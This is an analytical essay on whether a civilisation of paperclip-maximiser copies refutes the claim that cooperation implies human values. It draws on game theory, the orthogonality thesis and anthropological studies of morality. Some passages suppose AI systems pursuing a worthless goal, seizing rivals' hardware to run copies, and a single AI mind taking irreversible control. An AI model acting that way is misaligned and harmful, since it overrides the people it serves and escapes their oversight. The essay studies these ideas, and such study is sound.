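# The Paperclip-Maximiser Civilisation as a Counterexample to the Claim That Cooperation Implies Human Values

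## The claim and the imagined civilisation

The paperclip-maximiser civilisation is a thought experiment about the relation between cooperation and morality. The imagined civilisation consists of an enormous number of copies of one artificial agent, and each copy wants only that as many paperclips as possible exist. The copies mine ore, draw wire and run factories together, and since they all want the same thing, they seem to have no reason to cheat, rob or fight one another. They also seem to have none of the values that people prize in each other. The example therefore looks like a counterexample to a claim, here called the implication, that some writers on evolution and artificial intelligence (AI) find plausible. The claim is that agents able to cooperate on a large scale will have human values, because large-scale cooperation requires fairness, honesty and loyalty.

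### One paperclip maximiser

The civilisation is made up of many paperclip maximisers. The paperclip maximiser is an older example of a capable agent whose only final goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. An agent wants its final goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals only for what they bring about, as most people want money.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where he argued that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, had mentioned a machine making endless paperclips on a mailing list that March, some months before Bostrom presented his paper, and it is unclear which of them thought of it first. Bostrom imagined programmers who specify the wrong goal. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip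 maximizer")*, Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant a system whose designers gave it some other goal, but whose internal processes then settled on a worthless one. This difference in how the goal arises does not affect the question of cooperation.

Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, defines the agent exactly by its utility function, a rule that assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The maximiser's number is the total time that all paperclips exist, in seconds, over the lifetime of the universe, so one clip that lasts two hours counts as much as two that last an hour each. The agent can make mistakes, but it must choose, among the actions whose consequences it has assessed, the one it expects to lead to the most paperclips. It would not rewrite its utility function, because it would expect fewer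 paperclips if it did.

Whether an agent could be both very intelligent and this single-minded depends on the orthogonality thesis, according to which more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom (2012) named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He draws support from David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, which would mean that an agent could learn everything there is to know and still want paperclips. But he does not rely on Hume. Even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, an agent might plan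 superbly and lack the faculty needed to grasp them. The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom adds that it does not imply that building an agent with a chosen goal would be easy.

Heylighen (2026) disputes the thesis in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, arguing that an intelligence separated from values would run into the frame problem, the difficulty of telling which of countless facts and options matter to a task. He argues that the options multiply so fast that no physical computer could evaluate a realistic utility function. Living things cope because evolution has given them preferences that rule out most bad options before they do harm, as when an animal spits out a bitter berry. If he is right, nobody will ever build a brilliant agent that cares only about paperclips. But his argument is about what is physically possible, and such an agent could still be logically possible.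 A defender of Bostrom can also reply that a capable maximiser would have many learned rules of thumb about relevance, all of them instrumental, and that Arbital's definition already allows for an agent that works from rough estimates.

### What the implication could mean

A lone maximiser does not test the claim that cooperation implies human values, because it has nobody to cooperate with. The older LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* stated that human values "don't spontaneously emerge" from a generic optimisation process; the later version says they "seem unlikely to". Someone who believes the claim can accept either statement about a single optimiser and still hold that human values would emerge in a population whose members have to cooperate. Bostrom leaves room for this view, since he thinks an intelligent alien from a social species might well show loyalty to its group and resent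 free-riders, whereas an artificial mind need not care about such things at all.

The claim that cooperation implies human values has three versions. In the strongest, it is logically impossible for a population to cooperate on a large scale without human values. In a more modest version, selection usually produces human-like values, because when many agents compete, groups that cooperate tend to win, and what keeps them cooperating tends to resemble human morality. Beren Millidge defends something close to this, with conditions, in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the text of a talk from December 2025. Researchers at the company Softmax have a related hope. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?* (2025), they design simulations of many agents to encourage the evolution of cooperation, and want AI that is capable of genuine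 care. The third version is only about behaviour. In it, large-scale cooperators will treat one another much as decent people do, whatever their motives.

Much also depends on what "cooperation" means. It can mean working together for one end, as a rowing crew does, or restraint between parties whose ends conflict, as when two farmers who share a well each draw less than they would like. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) classify failures of the two kinds separately. They use "miscoordination" for cases where agents with the same goal fail to work together, and "conflict" for cases where agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none.

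"Human values" is an even looser term. It can mean caring about others for their own sake, following norms such as fairness and honesty, or behaving in any way that a human onlooker would recognise as decent. A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group follow and expect others to follow, often with some penalty for breaking it. People can have one of these without the others. For example, a judge may be scrupulously fair to litigants she dislikes, and a shopkeeper may give honest change only because he fears for his reputation. In the LessWrong discussion of Millidge's talk, *when does competition lead to recognisable values*, one commenter argued that allies who cooperate from calculation are not real friends, because they will turn on each other once cooperation stops benefiting them. The commenter said the same of allies who cooperate from useful habit, who will take only a little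 longer to turn. Showing that cooperation produces norms therefore does not show that it produces care.

### Games and goals

Game theory defines the two senses of cooperation exactly. A game here is any situation in which each party's outcome depends on the others' choices.

In a common-interest game, all the players rank every outcome in the same order. Any gain to one is then a gain to the rest, which is how *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) defines pure common interest. Hammond and colleagues point out that similar goals are not enough. Two people who want a prize that only one can win have similar goals but opposed interests, whereas team-mates who can win it only as a team have a common interest. Humans rarely fit the definition perfectly, since even team-mates may care who scores the winning point, but developers can give several AI systems exactly the same goal.

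In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A buyer and a seller, for example, both want the sale to go through but disagree about the price. The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose two traders agree to post each other goods, and each secretly decides whether to send them. If both send, each gains 3. If neither sends, each gains 1. If only one sends, the sender gains 0 and the other gains 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* labels these payoffs reward (R), punishment (P), sucker (S) and temptation (T), respectively, and the dilemma arises whenever T > R > P > S.

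Both traders keeping their goods is an equilibrium, because a trader who alone switched to sending would drop from 1 to 0. *Institutional AI* (2026) defines an equilibrium as a set of choices, a*, at which no player i can raise their utility, u(i), by changing only their own choice. Both traders sending would bring them 6 in total instead of 2, but it is not stable, because each could then gain 2 more by keeping the goods. A norm can change this. If the traders' guild fines anyone who keeps the goods 3, keeping yields 2 when the other trader sends and −2 when the other keeps, while sending still yields 3 and 0, so each trader does better by sending whatever the other does. People who think that cooperation needs honesty and fairness usually have this kind of situation in mind.

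The game a population of copies is playing depends on how their goal is worded. Philosophers call a goal or reason agent-neutral if one can state it in full without mentioning its holder, and agent-relative if one cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the distinction with a phone call. If I have reason to ring my friend because it would make someone happy, the reason is agent-neutral, and I could just as well ring a stranger who would be equally pleased. If it matters that the person is *my* friend, the reason is agent-relative. Derek Parfit, who introduced the two terms, called a moral theory agent-neutral if it gives everyone common aims and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims.

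"More paperclips exist" is an agent-neutral goal, so two copies that hold it want the same state of the world. If they have one spool of wire between them, each wants it to go to whichever copy will waste less of it. "I make more paperclips" is an agent-relative goal. Each copy that holds it wants the wire for itself, so the two are in a mixed-motive game even though their programs are identical.

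### Building the civilisation

The imagined civilisation begins with one maximiser running on a computer. Bostrom observed in 2003 that once the first artificial mind exists, another copy costs almost nothing beyond the hardware, so such minds could soon be very numerous. This maximiser copies itself billions of times, and the copies spread over many planets. Each copy has the goal in its agent-neutral form. No one else exists, so the copies have no humans, staple maximisers or animals to bargain with or exploit.

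Yudkowsky (2004) had already described the central feature in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, a message to an AI mailing list. He wrote that a mind bent on turning everything into paperclips would have no conflict with distant parts of itself with the same goal. He explained shared goals among people in a similar way. Many unrelated inhabitants of Toronto would support a workable plan to turn it into a beautiful city of trees, because their brains develop a liking for such places without any reference to the self.

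The copies could divide their labour as finely as any human economy does, with some prospecting, some smelting and some doing physics. They would value knowledge, energy and each other's continued operation as means to making paperclips. A copy would have no reason to object to being turned into wire if that led to more paperclips. Bostrom makes a related point that software agents able to duplicate themselves easily need not care much about preserving any particular body.

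Each stipulation removes a possible source of conflict. The copies could compete if their goals were agent-relative, they would encounter different goals if outsiders were present, and their own goals might diverge if copying were imperfect.

### What would defeat the implication

A single coherent case, however unlikely or hard to build, is enough to refute the claim that cooperation logically implies human values. The critic has to show that the copies cooperate and that they lack human values, and both depend on what the terms mean. The civilisation looks like a straightforward refutation if cooperation means working together for one end and human values mean caring about others for their own sake. But if cooperation means restraint between parties whose ends conflict, the copies do not cooperate, because they have no conflicting ends.

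A claim about the usual outcome of selection can be true even if exceptions are possible, just as ravens are usually black even though an occasional one is albino. To challenge such a claim, the critic needs evidence either that populations like this one would arise often and compete successfully with others, or that the conditions in which selection favours human-like values are rare. Bostrom's remark that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to create than one with humanlike values gives the critic a starting point. But he wrote that in 2012, and Heylighen now points to language models, which he says absorb human values along with human knowledge because they learn from human text.

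To refute the version about behaviour, the critic must describe conduct that accompanies large-scale cooperation and that a human onlooker would not recognise as decent. Showing that the civilisation lacks inner warmth is not enough. Breaking up a working colleague for wire might qualify, although a defender will say that the colleague would have agreed to it.

There are three views of the example. The first is that it succeeds as a counterexample, because the copies cooperate as well as any society could without human values. The second is that it does not address the claim, because clones with one goal are a degenerate case of cooperation. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) supports this view by describing games with a fully shared goal as a particularly easy case that sidesteps the harder problems, and Millidge concedes that many human values would disappear where defection was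 impossible. The third is that the civilisation is harder to realise than it looks, because agents with identical goals can still fail to coordinate, may have trouble trusting one another's reports, and may not keep identical goals for long.

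## The case that a shared goal makes human values unnecessary

Fairness, honesty and loyalty help people work together when their interests conflict. Those who think the paperclip civilisation is a counterexample argue that agents who share a single agent-neutral goal have no such conflicts, and so can cooperate without these values. The prisoner's dilemma is a good test of this argument.

### A prisoner's dilemma in paperclips

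Suppose two agents each run a paperclip factory. One has spare steel and the other has spare coal. Each must decide whether to send its surplus to the other (cooperate) or keep it (defect), without knowing what the other will do. The outputs, in millions of paperclips, have the same pattern as the payoffs of the two traders described earlier.

| Choices | First factory | Second factory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
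| Both send | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Only the first sends | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second sends | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Neither sends | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If each agent wants its own factory to make as many paperclips as possible, each will keep its surplus, for the same reason that each trader does better by keeping the goods.

Suppose that both agents want as many paperclips as possible to exist, whoever makes them. If the other agent sends, sending brings the total to 6 and keeping brings it to 5. If the other agent keeps, sending brings the total to 5 and keeping brings it to 2. Sending is best in both cases, so there is no dilemma and the agents don't need a guild to fine them for keeping. In the usual notation, an agent that wants to maximise the total will always send if 2R > T + S > 2P, which here is 6 > 5 > 2.

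The prisoner's dilemma depends on what the players care about. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a prosecutor offers a deal to two bank robbers in separate cells, each of whom cares much more about their own freedom than about the other's welfare. Without that assumption, the same prison sentences need not produce a dilemma.

As Adams (1989) reports, Derek Parfit called a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, the aims it gives each of them are certain to be worse achieved than if nobody had. "Make as many paperclips as I can" is self-defeating in this sense, since two agents who follow it make 1 million each and two who ignore it make 3 million each. Parfit held that consequentialism cannot be self-defeating in this way, because it gives everyone the single aim of making outcomes as good as possible. Nor can the goal "more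 paperclips exist". When the copies reach the highest total open to them, no copy could have raised it by acting differently, so all of them have followed the goal successfully, and doing so is therefore not certain to leave fewer paperclips than ignoring it. Almeida (1999) likewise concludes that in familiar prisoner's dilemmas the agent-neutral pursuit of everyone's utility is not collectively irrational, whereas egoism appears to be.

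### When the best total is unequal

In this first game, the copies share and come out equal, much as two decent people would. A small change to the numbers makes the copies behave differently from decent people. Suppose one large furnace is so efficient that a factory with all the steel and coal makes 7 million paperclips instead of 5 million. Agents who count only their own output still face a prisoner's dilemma, because 7 > 3 > 1 > 0. But the totals are now 6 million if both send, 7 million if only one sends and 2 million if neither does. The total is highest when one factory gets everything and the other stands idle, so the copies choose that outcome without complaint, though they still have to settle which factory will be idle.

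Two human owners could also produce 7 million, but they would need an agreement. The owner of the idle factory would want a share of the output, perhaps half, which would give each of them 3.5 million instead of 3 million. Once she has sent her coal, she depends on the other owner to keep his word or on a court to make him. A sense of fairness helps them agree on the split, and honesty lets her rely on his promise. The copies need neither, because the copy in the idle factory has lost nothing it wanted and so claims no share.

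The idle copy is trying to raise the total number of paperclips, so its apparent self-sacrifice is not altruism. Two perfect altruists, each wanting only the *other's* factory to make as many paperclips as possible, would both send their surplus, since this raises the other's output from 0 to 3 million or from 1 to 7 million. Together they would make 6 million, fewer than the copies make. An altruist cares about someone in particular, whereas a copy values the other copy only as a means of raising the total.

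The copies would also lack other moral attitudes. People are grateful for favours that others might have withheld, but no copy would withhold anything that led to more paperclips. People feel resentment when they are wronged, but a copy that loses its coal to a better furnace has no grievance. Rights protect individuals from being used for the sake of a larger total, but the copies want to be used that way. If a worn-out copy could make another thousand paperclips but its body contains enough metal for two thousand, it will help the others scrap it.

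Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes a society that routinely deletes its workers. The workers are emulations, computer programs that mimic individual people's brains closely enough to do the same work as those people. An employer could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. An employer could also train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. Emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape. Shulman used "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members would accept deletion because it served their shared aims.

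These cases show what a copy that wants only paperclips lacks, but liking paperclips is not itself the problem. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a sect of humans who spend their money on paperclips and stack them in their back gardens. They are kind, cooperative and law-abiding, and their neighbours have little reason to object. On Carlsmith's account, a nice agent gives other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake. The sect's members do this, but a copy acts on another copy's preferences only because they are the same as its own. If a fault made one copy start wanting staples, the others would give its new wishes no weight.

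### Selfishness as an evolved trait

Yudkowsky (2001) argued in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that selfishness, in the broad sense of having goals centred on oneself, is an evolved trait that a designed mind need not have. This is a reply to critics who might doubt that a capable agent could be so indifferent to itself, because intelligent animals generally look after themselves. Natural selection acts mainly on individuals, so it favoured instincts that serve whoever has them. Human goals therefore contain the variable "I", which each person fills in with their own name, but someone who designs a goal can leave that variable out.

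Yudkowsky argued that a self-centred goal system is "something that's added, not something that's taken away", so an AI without one is neither selfish nor altruistic. He thought it a mistake to picture an unselfish machine, as people often do, as a person whose suppressed self-interest will break out again. Such an AI would maintain its own hardware because it is useful, just as people look after their computers. He also denied that a mind would come to value itself just because it can represent itself. If self-reference had that effect, he argued, the goal system would value the goal system and not the whole agent. Humans value the whole person because the whole person is what reproduces.

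Yudkowsky used retaliation to show how an agent could act as humans do without the human motive. An AI might work out that hitting back deters attackers, and then hit back only when this served its goal. Humans have an instinct for retaliation partly because genes cannot store a chain of reasoning, and partly because neurons, at around 200 cycles a second, are too slow for thinking things through in a fight. A computer running billions of steps a second can work out the answer afresh each time. Yudkowsky guessed that a built-in reflex would make it at most about 1% faster, and the reflex would sometimes fire when retaliation did more harm than good. The copies could therefore stop a faulty copy from wasting wire without being angry with it.

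Yudkowsky also answered the objection that a community of selfish AIs might outperform one with a shared goal, just as market economies have outperformed planned ones. He replied that agents with a shared goal can imitate a market whenever a market works best. The paperclip copies could auction wire, for example, if bidding were the best way to find the factory that would use it most efficiently, and drop the auctions if another method did better. Selfish agents have fewer options because they can use only arrangements that each of them finds worth joining. On this view, markets are so productive among humans because they allow selfish agents to work together at all.

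This argument makes an unselfish agent more plausible, but Yudkowsky had in mind an AI whose programmers specify its goals rather than one that evolves. Heylighen's point that language models absorb values from human text suggests that some real systems could acquire human attitudes another way. And if selection makes agents selfish, selection among imperfect copies of an AI might make them selfish too.

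### The costs of disagreement

If the copies have no conflicts of interest, they may cooperate better than people can. Wei Dai, who writes about AI and decision theory, gave an economic reason to expect this in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Many industries become more efficient as they grow, partly because they can spread fixed costs over more output. Mergers can help too. If a wire monopoly charges a paperclip monopoly more than the wire costs to make, the paperclip company buys less wire and makes fewer paperclips. If the two merge, the wire division can supply the paperclip division at cost.

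Companies nevertheless stop growing at some point. Dai argued that this is because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. Employees pursue their own ends at their employer's expense, so managers have to monitor and audit them. People spend effort signalling how good they are. Trades fall through because buyers suspect that sellers are hiding defects. Dai attributed all these costs to differences in values, and argued that a company staffed by AGIs that all want what its chief executive wants would avoid almost all of them. He added that an economy run entirely by copies of one AGI might produce the most output, and expected that some countries might put all their industries under a single AGI to outcompete the rest.

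Dai reached this conclusion by reasoning about incentives, without measuring any of the costs. He also restricted it to costs that come from differing values. A mine and a factory on different planets would still have different information, and messages between them would still take minutes or hours. But his conclusion does not depend on the AGIs having an explicit utility function, so Heylighen's argument that no physical computer could evaluate one is not a reason to dismiss it.

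Millidge illustrates the same idea with ancient Egypt, though he defends a version of the claim that cooperation implies human values. An empire that conquers land gains resources, which pay for more troops, which conquer more land. He argues that this did not continue until the pharaohs ruled the world because a pharaoh cannot lead every campaign or collect every tax himself. He has to appoint a general, who may want to become pharaoh, and officials, who may keep the taxes. An AI in the pharaoh's position could send a copy of itself instead of a general and stay in constant contact with it.

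The illustration works only if the pharaoh's goal is agent-neutral. If he wants Egypt to be as large as possible, whoever rules it, then his exact copy wants this too and gains nothing by rebelling. But if he wants to rule Egypt himself, the copy will want to rule in his place, and making it a general would be dangerous.

### Making allies instead of winning them

The copies have no outsiders to deal with, but copies in a more crowded world might. This matters for the version of the implication that says selection usually produces human-like values, because those values are supposed to help by attracting allies. Yudkowsky agreed that an agent surrounded by others of roughly equal power has good reason to form alliances, even if all it wants is to build a 200-foot cheesecake. He distinguished such alliances from lasting friendship, which survives periods when it brings no benefit. Humans may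 have evolved lasting friendship because fortunes change unexpectedly and because people prefer allies who will not desert them. He thought a designed mind would have this trait only if somebody put it there.

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised the possibility that an AI might not need to attract allies. He observed that a human who wants allies has to be cooperative or charismatic, or share the spoils. An AI can do all of this, but it can also copy itself, and might even take over its rivals' chips to run more copies. This could remove much of the advantage of getting on with others. Byrnes presented the argument as one of several beliefs that lead people to doubt that AIs will respect one another's boundaries, and said he had no strong position himself.

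Each copy needs hardware, and an AI that seizes hardware may provoke its rivals into uniting against it. But Shulman argued that groups of copies could also win by peaceful competition. If anyone can copy a skilled emulation, emulations will multiply until their wages barely cover the rent on their hardware. A lineage with even a modest advantage in productivity could then outbid the others for hardware, and he claimed that the willingness to accept deletion would provide such an advantage. He therefore expected superorganisms to dominate an unregulated market.

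The economist Robin Hanson discussed this proposal in *Shulman On Superorgs*, including whether having the same values throughout puts a large system at a disadvantage. Shulman answered that values take up very little storage. Working out which actions serve them may take a lot of resources, but putting the same small file in every part of the system should take no more than putting a different one in each.

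Shulman's prediction only partly challenges the idea that competition favours human-like values, because emulations start out with human minds and some might accept deletion for very human reasons. Shulman compares them to a soldier who is willing to die for her country, and who would do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life's work. In a seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to intelligent software in general, which need not start with anything like patriotism. He also warned that competition among emulations might eventually lead to quite inhuman values.

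### What follows if the premises hold

The argument has three premises: that a population with one agent-neutral goal is possible, that its members could cooperate on a large scale, and that they would lack human values. If all three are true, cooperation does not logically imply human values. Dai, Shulman and Byrnes offer reasons to doubt that selection usually produces human values, but no observed cases.

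Critics who regard clones as a degenerate case dispute that the copies cooperate in the relevant sense. The idle factory also supports their view, because the copy that runs it gives up nothing it wants. Hume and Rawls held related views about when justice is needed. Other critics doubt that identical goals guarantee coordination, trust or lasting agreement. If the copies needed rules to secure these, some of the rules might resemble human norms of honesty and fairness, so the premise that the copies lack human values would also be open to dispute.

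## The case that cooperation produces human-like values

Copies of a paperclip maximiser can do without fairness and honesty because none of them gains by cheating, but humans have never been in that position. People who think that cooperation produces human-like values argue that kindness, honour and a sense of justice exist because people with conflicting interests needed them to keep working together. Beren Millidge extends this argument to societies of AIs, and the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues have looked for evidence for it in human cultures.

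### From competition to values

Millidge was replying to a pessimistic view of competition that he took from *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. On this view, AIs can copy themselves quickly, so a world with many of them might soon be crowded and short of resources. AIs that only sought more resources would then outcompete any that used resources for other aims. Eventually only AIs that maximised power and resources would remain, and the values that designers had given the early AIs would be lost.

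Millidge objects that humans evolved under this kind of competition, so scarcity and selection cannot always destroy values. He also doubts that competition makes everything alike. Plankton compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. One reason is that the more common a species becomes, the more other species gain by specialising against it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. Millidge compares this to rivals banding together against whoever is about to take over. But plankton presumably have no values, as he admits, so the example shows only that competition need not end in uniformity.

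Millidge's own account begins with the advantage of numbers. When everyone fights alone, a few people who form a group can beat any of the others, so competition itself rewards cooperation. But a group that shares its food also feeds members who never hunt. Unless the hunters can stop this, idlers do better than hunters and the sharing breaks down, so only groups with defences against defection last. Millidge counts anger as one of these defences, because angry people punish cheats, and envy as another, because it turns people against anyone becoming powerful enough to ignore everyone else.

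The last step goes from these drives to values, which Millidge sees as learned shortcuts. People don't have time to work out, before every possible theft, whether the victim's friends would find out and retaliate, so they learn the rule "thou shalt not steal", which gives the right answer in most cases. Children pick up values mainly from the culture around them, and each generation refines what it inherits, until a society arrives at abstract ideas such as justice or liberalism. He thinks that little of this is special to humans, so societies of AIs might invent much the same values.

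Some of these steps are better supported than others. Cooperation has evolved independently many times, as Millidge says, but this does not show that affection or a sense of justice has. His examples of animals with human-like drives are mainly pets and other mammals. Since mammals share ancestors, affection in dogs and in people may have a single origin, which would make it weak evidence that unrelated minds would develop it too. Critics also deny that allies who cooperate out of useful habit are real friends, because people can drop a shortcut once it stops being useful.

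### Six conditions

Millidge lists six conditions for competition to have this result. The agents must have roughly equal power, be able to gain from dealing with one another, and need to guard against defection and deception. They must also have memories and reputations, be able to communicate well, and have limited computing power. The paperclip civilisation meets five of these conditions, at least nominally, but several of them have no effect there.

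Power has to be roughly equal because an agent stronger than all the others combined can do as it likes. An agent that is stronger than any one of the others, but not all of them together, still has to worry about coalitions. The copies run the same program and could all have similar hardware. But even if one copy controlled a planet of factories and another had a single drill, the weaker copy would have nothing to fear, because they have the same goal.

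Agents with opposite goals cannot gain from dealing with each other, since whatever helps one harms the other. Millidge worries that single-minded AIs might come close to this. An AI that cares only about paperclips and another that cares only about staplers have less to trade than two humans, who each want many things. The copies are at the other extreme. They are in a common-interest game, where all players have the same goal, so they have nothing to bargain over.

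If the traders who post each other goods will never meet again, each does better by keeping their own goods. Now suppose they deal repeatedly, and each remembers being cheated and never sends the cheat goods again. A cheat gains 2 today (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later deal (1 instead of 3), so honesty is better if the traders expect more than one further deal on average. If each deal has probability *w* of being followed by another, the expected number of further deals is *w*/(1 − *w*), which is more than one when *w* is above ½. Reputation gives traders the same reason to be honest with strangers, because a cheat also loses deals with everyone who hears about the cheating.

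Millidge favours a more lenient strategy called forgiving tit-for-tat. The player opens by cooperating (the transcript of his talk wrongly has the player open by defecting), then copies the other player's last move but overlooks an occasional defection. The copies could remember past dealings, but they don't need any such strategy. A copy would send its coal to a better furnace even if the two factories would never deal again. The others would use its reputation to judge its skill and state of repair, not whether it could resist temptation.

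Communication helps agents negotiate and settle disputes. Millidge expects AIs to communicate much better than humans, because they could share their internal states directly instead of putting everything into words. This should be especially easy for copies of the same program.

Limited computing power matters because an agent that could always calculate when defecting would benefit it would not need shortcuts. It might still cooperate, perhaps always, but Millidge thinks it would not have values in the sense moral philosophers mean. The copies also have limited computing power, so they would learn shortcuts about ore, furnaces and which machines to repair first, but they would not need one to stop them stealing from each other.

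The civilisation fails the remaining condition because its members have no defection to prevent. Millidge imagines a similar outcome among AIs that read one another's source code and thoughts so well that none can cheat unnoticed. He says that a world where defection and deception were impossible would be a utopia in some sense, but that "a lot of what we think of as human values will actually disappear". Cooperation among the copies is even more secure, because Millidge's AIs might start cheating again if the monitoring broke down.

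Millidge's account therefore implies that the copies would cooperate on a vast scale and lack many human values. He claims only that cooperation produces human-like values under certain conditions. The civilisation does not meet those conditions, so it is not a counterexample to his claim.

The civilisation could still matter to Millidge's argument if real populations often came to resemble it. He thinks that in a world with many kinds of AI, the others would have strong reasons to unite against a paperclip maximiser. But he suspects that AIs may not meet several of his conditions, because some may become far more powerful than the rest, monitor one another perfectly or merge. He thinks it increasingly likely over time that a single mind will end up in control, and that this would be irreversible.

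He hopes that a mind formed by merging many others would have widely appealing values, since nobody who was indifferent to paperclips would join a mind that wanted only paperclips. Yet he also mentions a proposal by the AI researcher Andrew Critch for combining agents' utility functions in a weighted mix. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser could merge on those terms, and the new mind would want both.

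### Evidence from human societies

According to Curry's theory of morality-as-cooperation, human morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to the recurring problems of cooperation in human life. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse use game theory and evolutionary biology to identify seven such problems. They predict that people everywhere will regard the behaviour that solves each problem as morally good.

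To test this, they used an archive of anthropologists' descriptions of societies around the world. They took a standard sample of 60, chosen to represent all the main regions and to limit the number that had borrowed customs from one another. The archive has at least 1,200 pages on each of these societies, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived in each for more than a year. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources and recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad.

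| Behaviour | Problem that it helps to solve | Favourable passages | Societies (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | Allocating resources among relatives | 214 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | Coordinating for mutual benefit | 127 | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | Exchange that free-riders could exploit | 151 | 43 |
| Being brave | Settling conflicts by displaying strength | 101 | 32 |
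| Respecting superiors | Settling conflicts by giving way | 133 | 35 |
| Dividing disputed resources | Bargaining over something divisible | 17 | 9 |
| Respecting property | Conflict over something that another person holds | 218 | 54 |

Curry and colleagues found 962 moral judgements of cooperative behaviour, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who, according to one ethnographer, admire people who steal openly because it shows they fear no one. Curry and colleagues interpret this as one cooperative value, the display of strength, outweighing another, and note that seven other passages about the Chuuk approve of respecting property.

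The result is strong evidence that no society in the sample simply despises loyalty or reciprocity, but it is weaker as a count of judgements because the coding rules made favourable results easy to find. The phrase "property rights" or "family loyalty" alone counted as approval. Two of the authors, who knew the hypothesis, coded all the paragraphs. A third person, who did not know it, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two considered relevant. Agreement between the two sets of codes was moderate, at 0.58 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, and the coders settled their differences by discussion. They disagreed about whether a passage contained a moral judgement, but never about whether the judgement was favourable.

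The implication is about fairness, honesty and loyalty, and the evidence for them is uneven. Loyalty to the group appeared in 44 societies but fairness in only nine, and agreement between coders on fairness was poor (0.14). Curry and colleagues explain that they counted only cases in which people divided something to settle or prevent a dispute, which left out a great deal of praise for sharing in general. They also suggest that people in these societies dealt more with relatives, neighbours and superiors than with strangers of equal status. Honesty was not among the seven behaviours studied. Curry and colleagues list it with chastity, hospitality and hard work as something the theory may or may not be able to explain.

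In *Moral universals* (2024), Alfano, Cheong and Curry extended the test to 256 societies by having a computer count words associated with each value, such as "alliance" for group loyalty and "split the difference" for fairness. They estimated that most of the values were present in most societies, with fairness again the rarest, at 47%. But the method exaggerates how common the values are. In the original 60 societies, it found fairness in 58%, while human coders had found it in 15%. It correctly picked out 110 of 138 paragraphs about family values, but also picked out 469 that the human coders had not put in that category. Malik, Youk and colleagues (2025) have since built another dictionary of value-related words from crowd-sourced annotations and tried it on texts such as news reports and presidential speeches.

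Spot checks turned up more apparent exceptions. One ethnographer reported that the !Kung San of southern Africa do not value fighting and that their heroes are healers. Others described admiration for theft among Bedouin, Greek, Pashtun and Wogeo people, including a Bedouin saying that taking an enemy's cattle is an exploit, not robbery. Alfano and colleagues think these cases show cooperative values competing with each other, as with the Chuuk. They may be right, but the theory has seven values, and a defender can usually find one that explains an exception.

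In comments published with the 2019 study, the psychologist Paul Bloom argued that cooperation cannot be enough to produce morality, because rats and dogs cooperate and presumably have no idea of right and wrong. This directly challenges the strongest version of the claim that cooperation implies human values. Curry and colleagues replied that moral judgements feel objective because some things really do promote cooperation and others do not, and that this feeling may help people cooperate. Their reply might explain why humans moralise, but it does not show that every cooperator would.

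Bloom and two other psychologists, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, also pointed to moral rules that seem to have little to do with cooperation, such as those about masturbation, the treatment of the dead and the killing of cows. Some rules even prevent cooperation. A ban on selling kidneys, for example, rules out deals that both parties want. Curry and colleagues answered that sexual morals may solve problems of cooperation about sex, and that Hindus may protect cows because they regard them as family or as a mark of group identity. They added that solutions that evolved for old problems can misfire on new ones, such as organ transplants.

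The philosopher David Wong argued that morality also includes ideals of a worthwhile life, such as the grace of a well-performed Confucian ritual. The reply was that people have many goals and only the cooperative ones are moral. This protects the cooperative theory of morality, but it weakens the case that cooperation produces human values. Love of beauty is a human value whether or not anyone calls it moral, and on this theory cooperation need not produce it.

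Every society in these studies consists of humans with partly conflicting interests, so the studies cannot show what agents with a single goal would be like. But the list of seven problems does suggest which values the copies would not need. They would not need reciprocity, because they have no free-riders to guard against. They would not need bravery or deference without contests of strength to settle, or fairness or property rights without rival claims to divide. Favouring relatives would mean nothing among identical copies. Only coordination for mutual benefit would still be a problem, because agents with the same goal may need conventions about who does what. Curry and colleagues link this problem to group loyalty, but loyalty usually means sticking with a group when you could gain by leaving or betraying it, and no copy would be tempted to do either.

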